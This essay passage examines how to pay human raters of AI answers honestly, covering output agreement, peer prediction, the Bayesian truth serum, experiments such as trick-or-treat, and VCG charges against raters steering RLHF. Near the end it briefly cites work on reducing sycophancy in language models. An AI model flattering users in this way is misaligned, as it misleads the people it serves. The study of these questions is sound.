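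The developer could also test raters' numeracy with a few questions about dice when recruiting them. Burdea and Woon recommend measuring numeracy in any study of beliefs, because low numeracy accounted for so much of the error in theirs. A rater who can't say how likely a die is to land on an even number may still be an excellent judge of prose, and the developer could use her choices without asking her for probabilities.

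Paying a rater to state her confidence accurately can affect which answer she picks. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) identifies when a researcher can pay people for their beliefs about their own choices without distorting those choices, and shows how to do it with variants of BDM.

Suppose a rater picks answer A or B and then states the chance that an expert will agree with her pick. She thinks the expert is 80 percent likely to prefer A. Under the binarized rule, she has an 84 percent chance of the prize if she picks A and reports 80, and the same chance if she picks B and reports 20, so the payment gives her no reason to pick the answer she thinks the expert would choose. Under a price list, her chance of the prize is 82 percent if she picks A but 52 percent if she picks B.

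The price list would suit a developer who wants raters to predict expert opinion. If the developer wants the rater's own preference, the same payment would give her a reason to pick A even if she preferred B. The developer could avoid this by asking every rater how likely the expert is to prefer A, whichever answer she picked, so that her choice doesn't affect her pay.

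## What happens when raters are paid according to one another's answers?

Comparisons of AI answers typically have no "true label" to score a rater against, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. A developer who wants to reward honest work can still compare each rater's choices with her colleagues', as Whitfill and Slocum did with their agreement bonuses. More elaborate rules can, in theory, reward honesty even from a rater with unusual tastes. But in the best-known experiment, many people learned to earn more by ignoring what they had seen, while most of those on flat pay were honest.

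### Paying raters to agree

The simplest rule pays a rater whenever her choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague who judged the same pair. Economists call this output agreement. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same label.

Suppose a rater earns $1 when her choice matches a colleague's. She prefers the shorter of two answers but expects 70 percent of her colleagues to choose the longer one. She earns 30 cents on average if she is honest and 70 cents if she chooses the longer answer, so she has a reason to lie even though she understands the rule. If everyone who shares her taste does the same, the reward model will be trained on data in which no one chose the shorter answer.

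Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives a similar example from the image game. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. A rule like this therefore collects, at best, what everybody already knows.

Output agreement rewards honesty if each rater thinks her colleagues are more likely than not to share her view. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this can be hard to guarantee when raters have to turn a detailed impression into a yes or no. Suppose average answer quality is 0, and the developer asks raters to judge each answer individually, marking it good if it seems better than 0.1 and bad otherwise. Each rater's impression mixes the answer's real quality with an equal amount of personal error.

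A rater whose impression is 0.11 should say "good", because the bar is 0.1. But she knows that some of her impression may be error, and there is only about a 48 percent chance that a colleague's impression is also above the bar. She therefore expects to earn more by saying "bad". If other borderline raters reason the same way, the bar in practice might rise to 0.13, then 0.16, and eventually nobody marks anything as good.

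### Scoring the prediction behind a choice

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a rule called peer prediction, which doesn't penalize minority views. It relies on a rater's own opinion being evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers the longer of two answers might expect 80 percent of her colleagues to prefer it too, while someone who prefers the shorter one might expect only 70 percent to prefer the longer. If the developer knows these figures, it can treat a choice of "longer" as a prediction that a colleague will choose "longer" with 80 percent probability, and a choice of "shorter" as a prediction of 70 percent. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score the prediction against that colleague's choice.

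With a quadratic rule that pays up to $1, the rater who prefers the shorter answer now earns slightly more by being honest, averaging 79 cents if she says "shorter" and 78 cents if she says "longer". She never has to state a percentage, but the developer has to know in advance how raters with each opinion expect the others to answer. Lehmann thinks developers are unlikely to know this in most real settings.

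Honesty is also her best choice only if her colleagues are honest. If they all say "longer" every time, she earns 96 cents by joining them and 91 cents by saying "shorter", whatever she thinks of the answers. Economists call a situation an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Here, everyone being honest is one equilibrium and everyone saying "longer" is another. The second pays each rater 96 cents, compared with about 83 for the first. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes this as typical of peer prediction.

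A payment rule based only on raters' reports cannot guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than lying, whatever the other raters do. If the other raters' reports are unrelated to the answers, the same report earns the most whether a rater prefers A or B. A second-price auction avoids this problem because a bidder's gain depends partly on her own value for the item.

### Asking a second question

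Under the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each rater says which answer she prefers and predicts what share of the other raters will choose each answer. She earns more if her prediction is accurate, and also if the answer she chose turns out to be more popular than the group predicted. The developer doesn't need to know how raters expect one another to answer.

The second part of the payment protects minority views. The rater who prefers the shorter answer expects 30 percent of the group to agree with her, and she knows that people who prefer the longer answer expect only 20 percent to choose the shorter one. The group's average prediction for the shorter answer should therefore be about 23 percent. She expects the shorter answer to get 30 percent, which is more than the group predicted, and the longer answer to get 70 percent, which is less than the 77 percent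 predicted. She therefore expects to earn more by answering honestly, even though most people disagree with her.

The original version needs a large group because it compares raters' predictions with the actual share who gave each answer. Later versions work with two or three people but are more complicated. Raters can still coordinate on a dishonest answer that pays at least as well. The second question also takes time on every pair, and the scoring is so hard to explain that most tests just told people they would earn more by answering honestly.

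### Subtracting agreement on unrelated pairs

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced another approach, which uses the many pairs each rater judges. In a simple version, a rater gains $1 if her choice matches a colleague's choice on the same pair, and loses $1 if it matches the colleague's choice on an unrelated pair. Someone who always says "longer" matches equally often in both cases, so her gains and losses cancel out on average.

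In the running example, raters prefer the longer answer about 78 percent of the time overall. When a rater prefers the shorter one and says so, her answer matches a colleague's 30 percent of the time on the same pair and 22 percent on an unrelated pair, so she gains about 8 cents. If she said "longer" instead, it would match 70 percent of the time on the same pair and 78 percent on an unrelated one, and she would lose 8 cents. The table shows average earnings per pair under three of the rules.

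| Rule | Everyone is honest | One rater always says "longer", the rest are honest | Everyone always says "longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 68.9 cents | 77.8 cents for that rater | 100 cents |
| Peer prediction (2005) | 82.9 cents | 82.7 cents for that rater | 96 cents |
| Subtracting unrelated agreement | 3.5 cents | 0 cents for that rater | 0 cents |

The developer can multiply the small payments in the last row, but it can't rule out every form of coordination. Lehmann notes that raters who all reported the opposite of what they thought would earn as much as honest ones.

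A more realistic danger is that raters share a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer. Rating screens usually show the two answers in random order, labelled A and B. If the developer compares the letters that raters chose, honest raters and those who use the shortcut both match colleagues on unrelated pairs half the time. The subtraction takes 50 cents from each of them, which brings back the flaw in output agreement. Among honest colleagues, a rater who always picks the longer answer earns 28 cents and an honest one earns 19. If everyone picks the longer answer, each rater earns 50 cents.

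The developer could fix this by recording choices as "longer" and "shorter", but raters might share some other shortcut, such as picking the answer with more bullet points. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a similar correction in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* to catch raters who copy a chatbot. They subtract agreement only across questions to which a chatbot gave the same answer.

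These rules also work better than output agreement when raters have detailed impressions. Frongillo and colleagues found that raters' threshold for calling an answer "good" often settles at a stable level instead of drifting away. In many cases, though, only one level is stable, and the developer can't choose it.

### The trick-or-treat experiment

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested how people behave when several equilibria are available in *Trick or Treat*. They recruited 1,988 workers on Mechanical Turk, who played 861 games based on a Halloween story. In each round, the players are children visiting a house that is equally likely to be either of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and both give gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player secretly receives one sweet and reports which kind it was to a clown, who pays according to everyone's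 reports.

Players earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which was between 10 cents and $1.50. They could see the payment table and a summary of the others' earlier claims, but they couldn't talk to one another. The instructions stressed that they could claim either sweet. Everyone had to pass a quiz before playing, and 79 percent of those who tried eventually did.

Under the first payment rule, a player who said "M&M's" earned $1.50 if a randomly chosen partner said the same, and a player who said "gummy bears" earned $1.20 if the partner matched. Mismatches paid 10 or 30 cents. Honest reporting was an equilibrium that paid an average of 91 cents a round, but players could each earn $1.50 a round if everyone always said "M&M's". The share of games in which everyone did so rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent. Only about 5 percent of games ended with everyone reporting honestly.

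Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to make coordination harder or less attractive. The groups had three players under the first two rules and four under the others.

| Payment rule | Pay per round if all say the same | Average pay if all are honest | Games ending in the most common coordinated pattern | Games ending with all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "M&M's" pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | 46% | About 5% |
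| Both sweets pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% | Under 4% |
| Uniform answers are not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% | 0% |
| Uniform answers pay very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | 0% |

Under the second rule, the groups that coordinated mostly chose gummy bears. Players explained afterwards that they had noticed gummy bears were slightly more common. The last two rules largely prevented coordination but did not make groups honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players guessed almost at random, perhaps because the payment table was too complex to work out.

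Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with about 15 percent of players under the first rule.

Misunderstanding can't explain most of what happened under the first two rules. Under the first, players earned an average of $1.13 a round, more than the 91 cents they would have earned by being honest. They understood the incentives well enough to find a weakness in them. The third rule removed that weakness, but it may have been too complicated for people to follow.

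### When honesty takes effort

The experiment was unusually favourable to flat pay. Players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no work, and Gao and colleagues suggest it may have been the easiest option. A rater has to read two answers before she can form an honest opinion, and flat pay doesn't reward her for reading them.

The players also stayed in the same groups for 20 or 30 rounds and could see what the others had claimed, so they had a chance to learn to coordinate. Gao and colleagues suggest shuffling the groups after every round in future experiments. The flat-pay players never saw anyone else's claims, so pay may not explain all of the difference in honesty.

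Lehmann describes an experiment in which Baillon, Peker and van der Zee measured effort directly. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could first do an extra unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box. One group received flat pay, another could bet on the correct box, and a third used peer betting, in which rewards depend on other people's answers. The researchers explained the payments fully without suggesting that honesty was best. The group that could bet on the correct box did the most extra work, followed by the peer-betting group and then the flat-pay group. Those who did more also guessed more accurately.

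### Predicting a trusted panel

Developers could also make coordination harder by having raters predict the answers of people known to be careful. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed this for forecasting questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. They divided skilled forecasters into two separate groups and rewarded each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

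Here too, the forecasters could coordinate without doing any research, by all submitting zero. But suppose they know that at least one of them always does the research, and that everyone who does it will reach the same answer. If the prize requires all of them to agree, the others can win only by doing the research as well. The assumption that careful people reach the same answer is plausible for a factual question but much less so for a question of style.

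Karger and colleagues tested a version of the method on ten questions whose answers they could check within a month, such as the number of new COVID-19 cases on a given day. The final sample was 1,284 people from Prolific, an online research platform. One group competed for $100 prizes by forecasting accurately. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier forecasting tournament. A third group could win the prizes only by lottery.

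On the main measure, the group that tried to match the superforecasters and the group that competed on accuracy were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than the lottery group. When the researchers also counted the forecasters' estimates of how far the outcome might vary, the matching group did slightly worse than the competing group.

However, the participants were predicting superforecasters, whose rewards did not depend on the participants' answers. The superforecasters competed to match the real outcomes, so, as Lehmann points out, participants may have treated their forecasts as a close substitute for the truth. The experiment is therefore better evidence for scoring people against a trusted panel than for having ordinary raters score one another.

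A forecaster who knows something the panel doesn't may also have a reason to leave it out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams rarely miss useful facts. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5 percent. Their answer works for information anyone could look up, but a rater with an unusual taste would still earn more by predicting the panel's taste than by reporting her own.

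### More than 25 rules, few real tests

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for questions whose answers nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using any of them yet. He mainly blames their complexity. If people can't see how their answers affect their pay, the payment rule can't influence them as its designers intended. Researchers have made newer rules more robust in theory, but often harder to explain, and many experiments have avoided explaining the rule at all.

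A few trials have had encouraging results. Students grading one another's work and online workers answering questions about themselves gave slightly better data under a rule called the peer truth serum, which pays more for agreeing on a rare answer. Participants were told the rule's basic features, though Lehmann doubts they understood the rule itself. Peer betting also led more people to admit breaking safety guidance on infectious disease, but participants said they understood the task less well.

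Lehmann argues that researchers should judge these rules against flat pay, because they can't score answers against the truth when nobody knows it. Flat pay mostly does well in that comparison. He also suggests testing simpler rules, and comparing two equally correct explanations of the same rule to see whether people behave differently. If they do, the experiment is testing the explanation as well as the rule.

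### Bonuses with a cutoff

Most proofs that honesty is an equilibrium assume that a rater cares only about her average score. But a developer might pay a bonus to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and the rater would then care about her chance of reaching it.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with a rule that subtracts unrelated agreement. Suppose the developer scores a rater on only two pairs, using each as the unrelated pair for the other. She always scores zero if she says "longer" both times, whereas honest answers score more on average but sometimes fall below zero. A bonus for everyone who scores at least zero would therefore favour the rater who always says "longer".

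They propose a stronger requirement called stochastically dominant truthfulness. If a rater's colleagues are honest, honesty must give her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. Honesty then remains her best choice however the bonus depends on the score, as long as a higher score never earns a smaller bonus. This holds whether she avoids risks or seeks them.

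One way to meet this requirement is a rule called enforced agreement, which fixes how many times each option counts in a rater's score. Suppose she judges 100 pairs and the developer sets a target of 50 "longer" and 50 "shorter". If she says "longer" 78 times, a computer randomly switches 28 of those choices to "shorter" before comparing her choices with a colleague's. Because the final count is always 50, she can't improve her score by saying "longer" more often, only by saying it on the right pairs. This works if a colleague is more likely to say "longer" when she prefers the longer answer than when she doesn't, even if most people prefer the longer answer either way.

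The guarantee for enforced agreement covers questions with two options, and honesty is still only an equilibrium. If the developer records choices as A and B, raters who all pick the longer answer will choose each letter about half the time. The computer will then switch few of their choices, and the raters will agree on nearly every pair. The guarantee doesn't extend to competitions either, because a dishonest strategy could improve a rater's chance of beating the others even if it lowers her score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues tested the rule on simulated raters, so it is unclear whether real ones would understand why a computer was switching their choices.

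A simpler rule may be enough for rankings. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, suggest asking raters to rank several items and paying them for each pair they order the same way as a colleague. They prove that this meets the stronger requirement if a colleague is always more likely to agree than disagree about each pair. They mention feedback on AI answers as a possible use.

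Their proof also assumes that nothing distinguishes one item from another before raters form their opinions. Visible features such as length can break that assumption. A rater who can see which answer is longer, and knows that most of her colleagues like long answers, is in the same position as the rater who earned 70 cents by lying. Chen and colleagues tested their rule on simulated data and a set of sushi rankings, not on people whose pay depended on it.

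### Using these rules with AI raters

No published experiment appears to have compared peer-based pay with flat pay among people judging AI answers. Some recent papers use peer-based rules without testing them on such raters. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of fairness in algorithms, paid a $5 "Honesty bonus" to the 10 percent of participants with the best scores on a simplified truth serum. Lehmann warns that paying only the top scorers distorts this kind of rule too. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum and related rules to reward language models during training, so the rules don't have to be explained to people.

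Raters who judge hundreds of pairs have time to learn which answers pay best, as the trick-or-treat players did. Coordinating would be harder if the developer changed their partners for every pair and hid their colleagues' choices. But raters might still find the same shortcut separately or hear about it from one another, since Gao and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers constantly talk on online forums.

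A developer considering peer-based pay could first try it on a random half of its raters and keep the rest on flat pay. Both groups could then answer golden questions in which the longer or more confident answer contains a clear error. If raters on peer-based pay chose the wrong answer more often, the developer would know that the bonus was doing harm. Higher agreement among those raters would be less informative, because it would not show whether they were more honest or were all guessing the majority view.

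## Is it enough to tell raters that honesty pays?

A developer who doubts that raters will follow a complicated payment rule could leave out the details and tell them only that honest answers earn the most. In Pittsburgh, students who heard only this were more honest than those who also saw the figures. Drazen Prelec recommended the same for the Bayesian truth serum because he thought the formula was too complex to explain. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It made people more honest in most of the experiments he reviewed, but two studies whose plans reviewers had approved in advance found no such benefit.

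### What the truth-serum experiments tested

In a typical test of the truth serum, one group hears that an algorithm will score their answers for truthfulness and that the highest scorers will earn a bonus. Another group gets flat pay. The first group never learns the formula, so the formula can't affect their answers unless they see their scores during the task. The researchers would have collected the same answers if they had secretly planned to hand out the bonuses at random. Lehmann therefore treats most of these studies as tests of the assurance that honesty pays, for which there is now much more evidence than for the truth serum itself.

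Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were fake, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was either lying or mistaken. They told one group that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty, and that the top third of scorers would earn $25 each. They asked the other group to be honest and paid $25 each to a randomly chosen third. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

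Without the assurance, the 10-cent payments raised the share of fake items that people claimed to recognise from 20 to 42 percent. With the assurance, the share was 14 percent whether or not people could earn the 10 cents. People given the assurance still recognised 57 percent of the real items, about the same as people with neither the assurance nor the payments, so they weren't simply answering "no" more often. They also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire.

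Weaver and Prelec also had people vote on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. In a real vote, 44 percent were in favour, compared with 76 percent in a hypothetical vote. When another group voted hypothetically after hearing that honesty would earn them more, 47 percent were in favour. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the assurance may have left some bias that the experiment was too small to detect.

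In *A penny for your thoughts*, Barrage and Lee (2010) had already run a similar experiment with students. The assurance removed only about a third of the bias. According to Lehmann, warning students about the bias beforehand worked just as well.

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the assurance that honesty pays on 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. About half were told that an algorithm would assess their truthfulness and that the top third would earn 50 cents. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

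| Experiment | What people reported | Without the assurance | With the assurance | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec | Recognising a fake item, for 10 cents | 42% | 14% | 0% |
| Weaver and Prelec | Voting to donate, hypothetically | 76% | 47% | 44% (real vote) |
| Barrage and Lee | Voting to donate, hypothetically | 81% | 66% | 40% (real vote) |
| Frank and colleagues | Getting heads, for 1 cent | 57% | 53% | 50% (fair coin) |

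Frank and colleagues then had about 3,000 workers roll dice and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. The assurance again reduced cheating but did not end it. Showing some of the assured workers the score each possible answer would earn did not significantly change how often they reported each number, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the assurance.

The assurance had less effect when people had little reason to misreport. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, asked people about their health and well-being and found that the assurance made no difference. They then preselected one answer, which usually makes people more likely to choose it. The assurance reduced this bias on the well-being questions, because people put in more effort, but not on the health questions. A rating screen that opens with one answer selected could cause the same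 bias.

The experiment closest to AI feedback is by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), who tested several incentive schemes on crowd workers judging the quality of content. Lehmann reports that the assurance that honesty pays led to more accurate judgements than a proper scoring rule, and that the difference was highly significant. This is surprising, because a scoring rule pays people for being accurate. However, people scored by the truth serum usually have to predict how others will answer too, and this may have made them think harder.

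### Two studies that found no benefit

Both of the less favourable studies were registered reports, in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. This makes it harder for researchers to change their analysis to get a better result, or for a journal to reject the study because its results are disappointing.

*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) repeated an experiment in which the assurance had changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, such as whether torture is ever permissible. This time, the assured group's answers did not differ significantly from those of people on ordinary pay, although the study, which planned for 175 people in each of four groups, could have missed a small effect. In another group, which did not hear the assurance, there was weak evidence that predicting other people's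 answers changed participants' own answers.

In *Does Truth Pay*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people online how far they agreed with ten sensitive statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Participants who were told that honesty pays agreed with the statements less than the others did, scoring about 23 compared with 25 on a scale from 10 to 50. Neville and Williams had expected them to admit to more unpopular opinions. To build trust, they gave some of these participants the chance to receive a bonus halfway through the study, but this made no clear difference.

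The lower scores could mean that people were more honest or less honest, because nobody knows what they really thought. Perhaps they considered the statements more carefully and rejected prejudices they would otherwise have agreed with. Or perhaps they knew the researchers would score their answers and gave the ones they expected the researchers to like. A developer would face the same uncertainty if an assurance changed which AI answers raters preferred.

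These results may be consistent with the earlier ones. The assurance worked best when people could earn a few cents by telling an obvious lie, whereas nobody in the registered reports could earn extra money by giving a particular opinion. Raters on flat pay can't either, but they can save time by not reading the answers. An assurance might help mainly by encouraging them to read more carefully.

### Trust, fear of detection and dislike of lying

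People who trusted the assurance in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment had a good reason to be honest. Anyone who claimed to recognise all 72 items would earn $7.20, at 10 cents each. A one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33 on average, and honest people could also earn 10 cents for each item they recognised.

Others may have been afraid of being caught. Frank and colleagues told people that researchers at MIT had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling". Lehmann compares this to the bogus pipeline, in which psychologists connect people to a fake lie detector. A rater who fears detection may try to look honest, which can differ from being honest.

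The experiment in *Honest Lies* separated the desire to be honest from the desire to look honest. Participants predicted the results of die rolls, then reported the results themselves, and were paid for accurate predictions under a proper scoring rule. They could have earned the most by making an extreme prediction and then reporting rolls that matched it. Many cheated when they reported the rolls, but they rarely made extreme predictions. About 95 percent were willing to give up some money to look honest, while only 44 percent showed a preference for being honest. A rater with the same priorities might choose whichever AI answer is easier to defend, such as the more polite one, even if she prefers the other.

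Many people also dislike the act of lying itself. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) cites an analysis of 90 papers on experiments in which people could lie for money with little risk of being caught. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

To see whether a designer could use this, Brown, Park and Velez had 159 people play a hiring game. In each round, a computer randomly made each of two workers a beginner or an expert, and the workers reported which they were. A third player earned more when the reports were true. Honesty was a dominant strategy, but a beginner lost nothing by claiming to be an expert. Two beginners earned $4 each if they both lied and $2 each if they both told the truth.

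In one version, workers typed "Option A" or "Option B", and beginners chose the honest option 20 percent of the time. In another, with identical payments, they typed "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", and beginners told the truth 65 percent of the time. Adding a third option that made it slightly riskier for beginners to pose as experts raised honesty only to about 27 percent with neutral labels, and the increase was not statistically significant.

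A developer could borrow this idea by having a rater confirm "I read both answers and I prefer B" instead of just clicking B. This might discourage someone who knows she hasn't read them. But the hiring game lasted only 13 rounds, and a rater who has to confirm the same sentence hundreds of times may stop noticing what it says.

Asking for a general promise seems less effective. Weaver and Prelec had some people sign an oath to tell the truth, then paid them 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. They claimed to recognise 52 percent of the fake items, compared with 21 percent for people who were offered the same 15 cents but heard the assurance instead. Jacquemet and colleagues had earlier found that an oath brought auction bids closer to people's induced values. Weaver and Prelec suggest that the oath worked better there because nobody had a financial reason to lie.

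It may also matter how obvious the lie is. A beginner who types "I am an expert" knows that this is false, whereas someone looking at a fake name can persuade herself that it sounds familiar. Raters often have only a slight preference between two answers, so they may convince themselves just as easily that they prefer the one that pays more.

### When the assurance isn't true

Under the binarized scoring rule, a developer can usually tell raters truthfully that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize. The same assurance may be false if raters' pay depends on one another's answers. Under the truth serum, for example, honesty is sure to pay best only if everyone else is honest and several assumptions about people's beliefs hold. Lehmann therefore thinks the assurance could be deceptive.

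His example is *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012), which surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists. Those told that the truth serum rewarded honest answers admitted to more questionable practices, especially ones psychologists considered hard to defend. But the survey also asked how many of the people who used these practices would admit it, so the researchers evidently expected some to lie. If some did, the theory could no longer guarantee that honest answers would earn the largest reward.

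In another case, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the truth serum to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. Lehmann found that an expert would have received a high score for predicting that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by 51 percent or more, but a negative score for predicting a rise of 26 to 50 percent. An expert who sincerely expected a rise of 26 to 50 percent would have done better by giving either of the two high-scoring answers.

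Weaver and Prelec's scores suggest that assuring people that honesty pays can help make it true. They calculated what the truth serum would have paid people who earned 10 cents per item and did not hear the assurance. In that group, claiming to recognise a fake item would have scored 0.23 on average, and denying it would have scored 0.08. Among people who were offered the same 10 cents but heard the assurance, a false claim scored −0.93 and a denial scored 0.27. The same formula penalised exaggeration only in the group where most people were honest. If enough raters stopped believing the assurance, it could become false for the rest.

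### What raters learn on the job

Most of these experiments took a single session, while raters may work for months and see many bonuses. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 27 people saw what the truth serum paid them after each item but received no explanation and no request to be honest. They claimed to recognise fewer fake items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed about as few as people who had heard the assurance from the start. This suggests that people can learn from their pay that honesty is worthwhile, so they could also learn from it when honesty isn't.

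If a developer pays for agreement but tells raters that honesty earns the most, a rater with unusual tastes will soon notice that her honest choices cost her money. She may tell other raters, and they may all start to doubt the developer's other instructions. Lehmann also notes that the assurance in Barrage and Lee's experiment made only women and inexperienced participants more honest, so it may work less well on people who have taken part in many studies.

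There is some evidence that misleading people does not always make them less honest. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* reports experiments with more than 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom received false information about the purpose of the study. This did not affect how they behaved in coin-flipping and die-rolling tasks. But being misled about the purpose of a short study is very different from being misled about one's pay.

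### Is it fair to withhold the rule?

A rater's bonus is part of her wages. If she doesn't know how the developer calculates it, she can't check the amount, challenge a mistake or judge whether the job is worth taking. Lehmann points out that researchers have given little thought to the ethics of these assurances, and warns that false ones, even well-intentioned, could damage the credibility of research.

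A developer could disclose the rule without filling the rating screen with figures. The instructions could include a short, true statement that honesty pays best and link to a page with the full rule and the calculation of each rater's bonus. Most raters, like the Pittsburgh students who saw no figures, would probably never look at the rule, but those who did could check that the statement was true. A developer that would worry about raters reading the rule probably shouldn't tell them that honesty pays best.

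With flat pay, the developer can tell raters something even simpler, that they earn the same amount whichever answer they choose. Flat pay doesn't reward careful reading, but the statement is true and easy to check, and it may reassure a rater who wrongly suspects that the developer wants a particular answer.

### Honest mistakes

Assuring raters that honesty pays can't help those who have misunderstood the task. Weaver and Prelec found that three of their fake items fooled people about equally often with and without the assurance. More than half of the assured participants claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43 percent claimed to know a film called *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Both closely resemble real things, so most of these people probably believed what they said. Similarly, a rater who thinks that "more helpful" means "more detailed" could honestly choose the wrong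 answer every time.

Even the word "honest" can be unclear. A rater might think it means reporting her own taste, applying the developer's guidelines as well as she can, or choosing the answer she thinks an expert would prefer. Weaver and Prelec told participants that answering truthfully meant considering each item carefully, being honest and avoiding mistakes. A developer would also need to say whose preference it wants. It could then ask new raters to judge a few practice pairs and explain their choices, which would reveal misunderstandings that a promise of higher pay cannot correct.

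## Can payments stop raters from exaggerating to steer the model?

A rater who cares how the finished model behaves can gain by exaggerating her preferences, even if her pay is flat. In theory, a charge that economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s removes this incentive, and researchers have recently adapted it to AI training. But people have to reason about the charge much as they would about a second-price auction, and the researchers have not tested it on real raters.

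### How exaggeration pays

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of steering. Model A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while model B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. One rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. The developer adds up each model's value to the two raters and picks A, by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her. A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins with 0.75. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the other rater gets nothing.

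Raters who only pick the better of two answers can also steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard training treats these picks much like votes in a Borda count, which scores each option by how often voters put it above another. Suppose three raters rank three answers B, A, C from best to worst, and two rank them A, B, C. If every rater compares every pair honestly, B wins 8 comparisons, A wins 7 and C wins none. If the two who favor A falsely claim that C is better than B, B drops to 6 wins and A comes first with 7.

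*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their reports. A rater who doesn't understand this might therefore be less likely to exaggerate, although she could still do so on a hunch.

### Paying for the loss to others

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) charge, everyone states what each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays for the loss her statement causes the others:

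charge = others' total value for the option that would win without her − others' total value for the option that wins with her.

Suppose one rater values model A at 3 and model B at 0, while two others each value B at 2 and A at 0. B wins by 4 to 3. If either B supporter had not taken part, A would have won by 3 to 2. Each B supporter therefore reduces the other two raters' total value from 3 to 2, so she pays 1. She still comes out 1 ahead. The A supporter didn't change the result, so she pays nothing.

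If the A supporter claims 5, A wins 5 to 4. The B supporters lose a total of 4, so she pays 4 for a model that is worth 3 to her. The table shows her outcome when B has more or less support.

| Others' total value for B | She claims 3 | She claims 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A wins, she pays 2 and gains 1 | A wins, she pays 2 and gains 1 |
| 4 | B wins, she pays nothing | A wins, she pays 4 and loses 1 |
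| 6 | B wins, she pays nothing | B wins, she pays nothing |

This is the second-price auction again, with the others' total in place of the highest rival bid. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the same reason, and claiming 5 is the same mistake as overbidding. The exaggerated claim costs her nothing in the first and third rows, so experience may not correct the mistake.

In a laboratory experiment from 2000, Attiyeh and colleagues found that people misreported under this charge, which is also called the pivot mechanism. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer cite the experiment in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*.

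The charge also fails if people exaggerate together. Suppose two raters value A at 1 each, and the others value B at 4 in total. If each A supporter claims 5, A wins by 10 to 4. A would still win by 5 to 4 if either supporter stayed away, so neither changes the result and neither pays.

### Charging raters for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the charge to raters who divide 100 percent between answers instead of picking one. In its example, one rater gives the first answer 60 percent and all the others give it 20. The developer takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100, which gives the first answer 33 percent. If that rater claims 87 percent instead, the result is the 60 percent she wanted.

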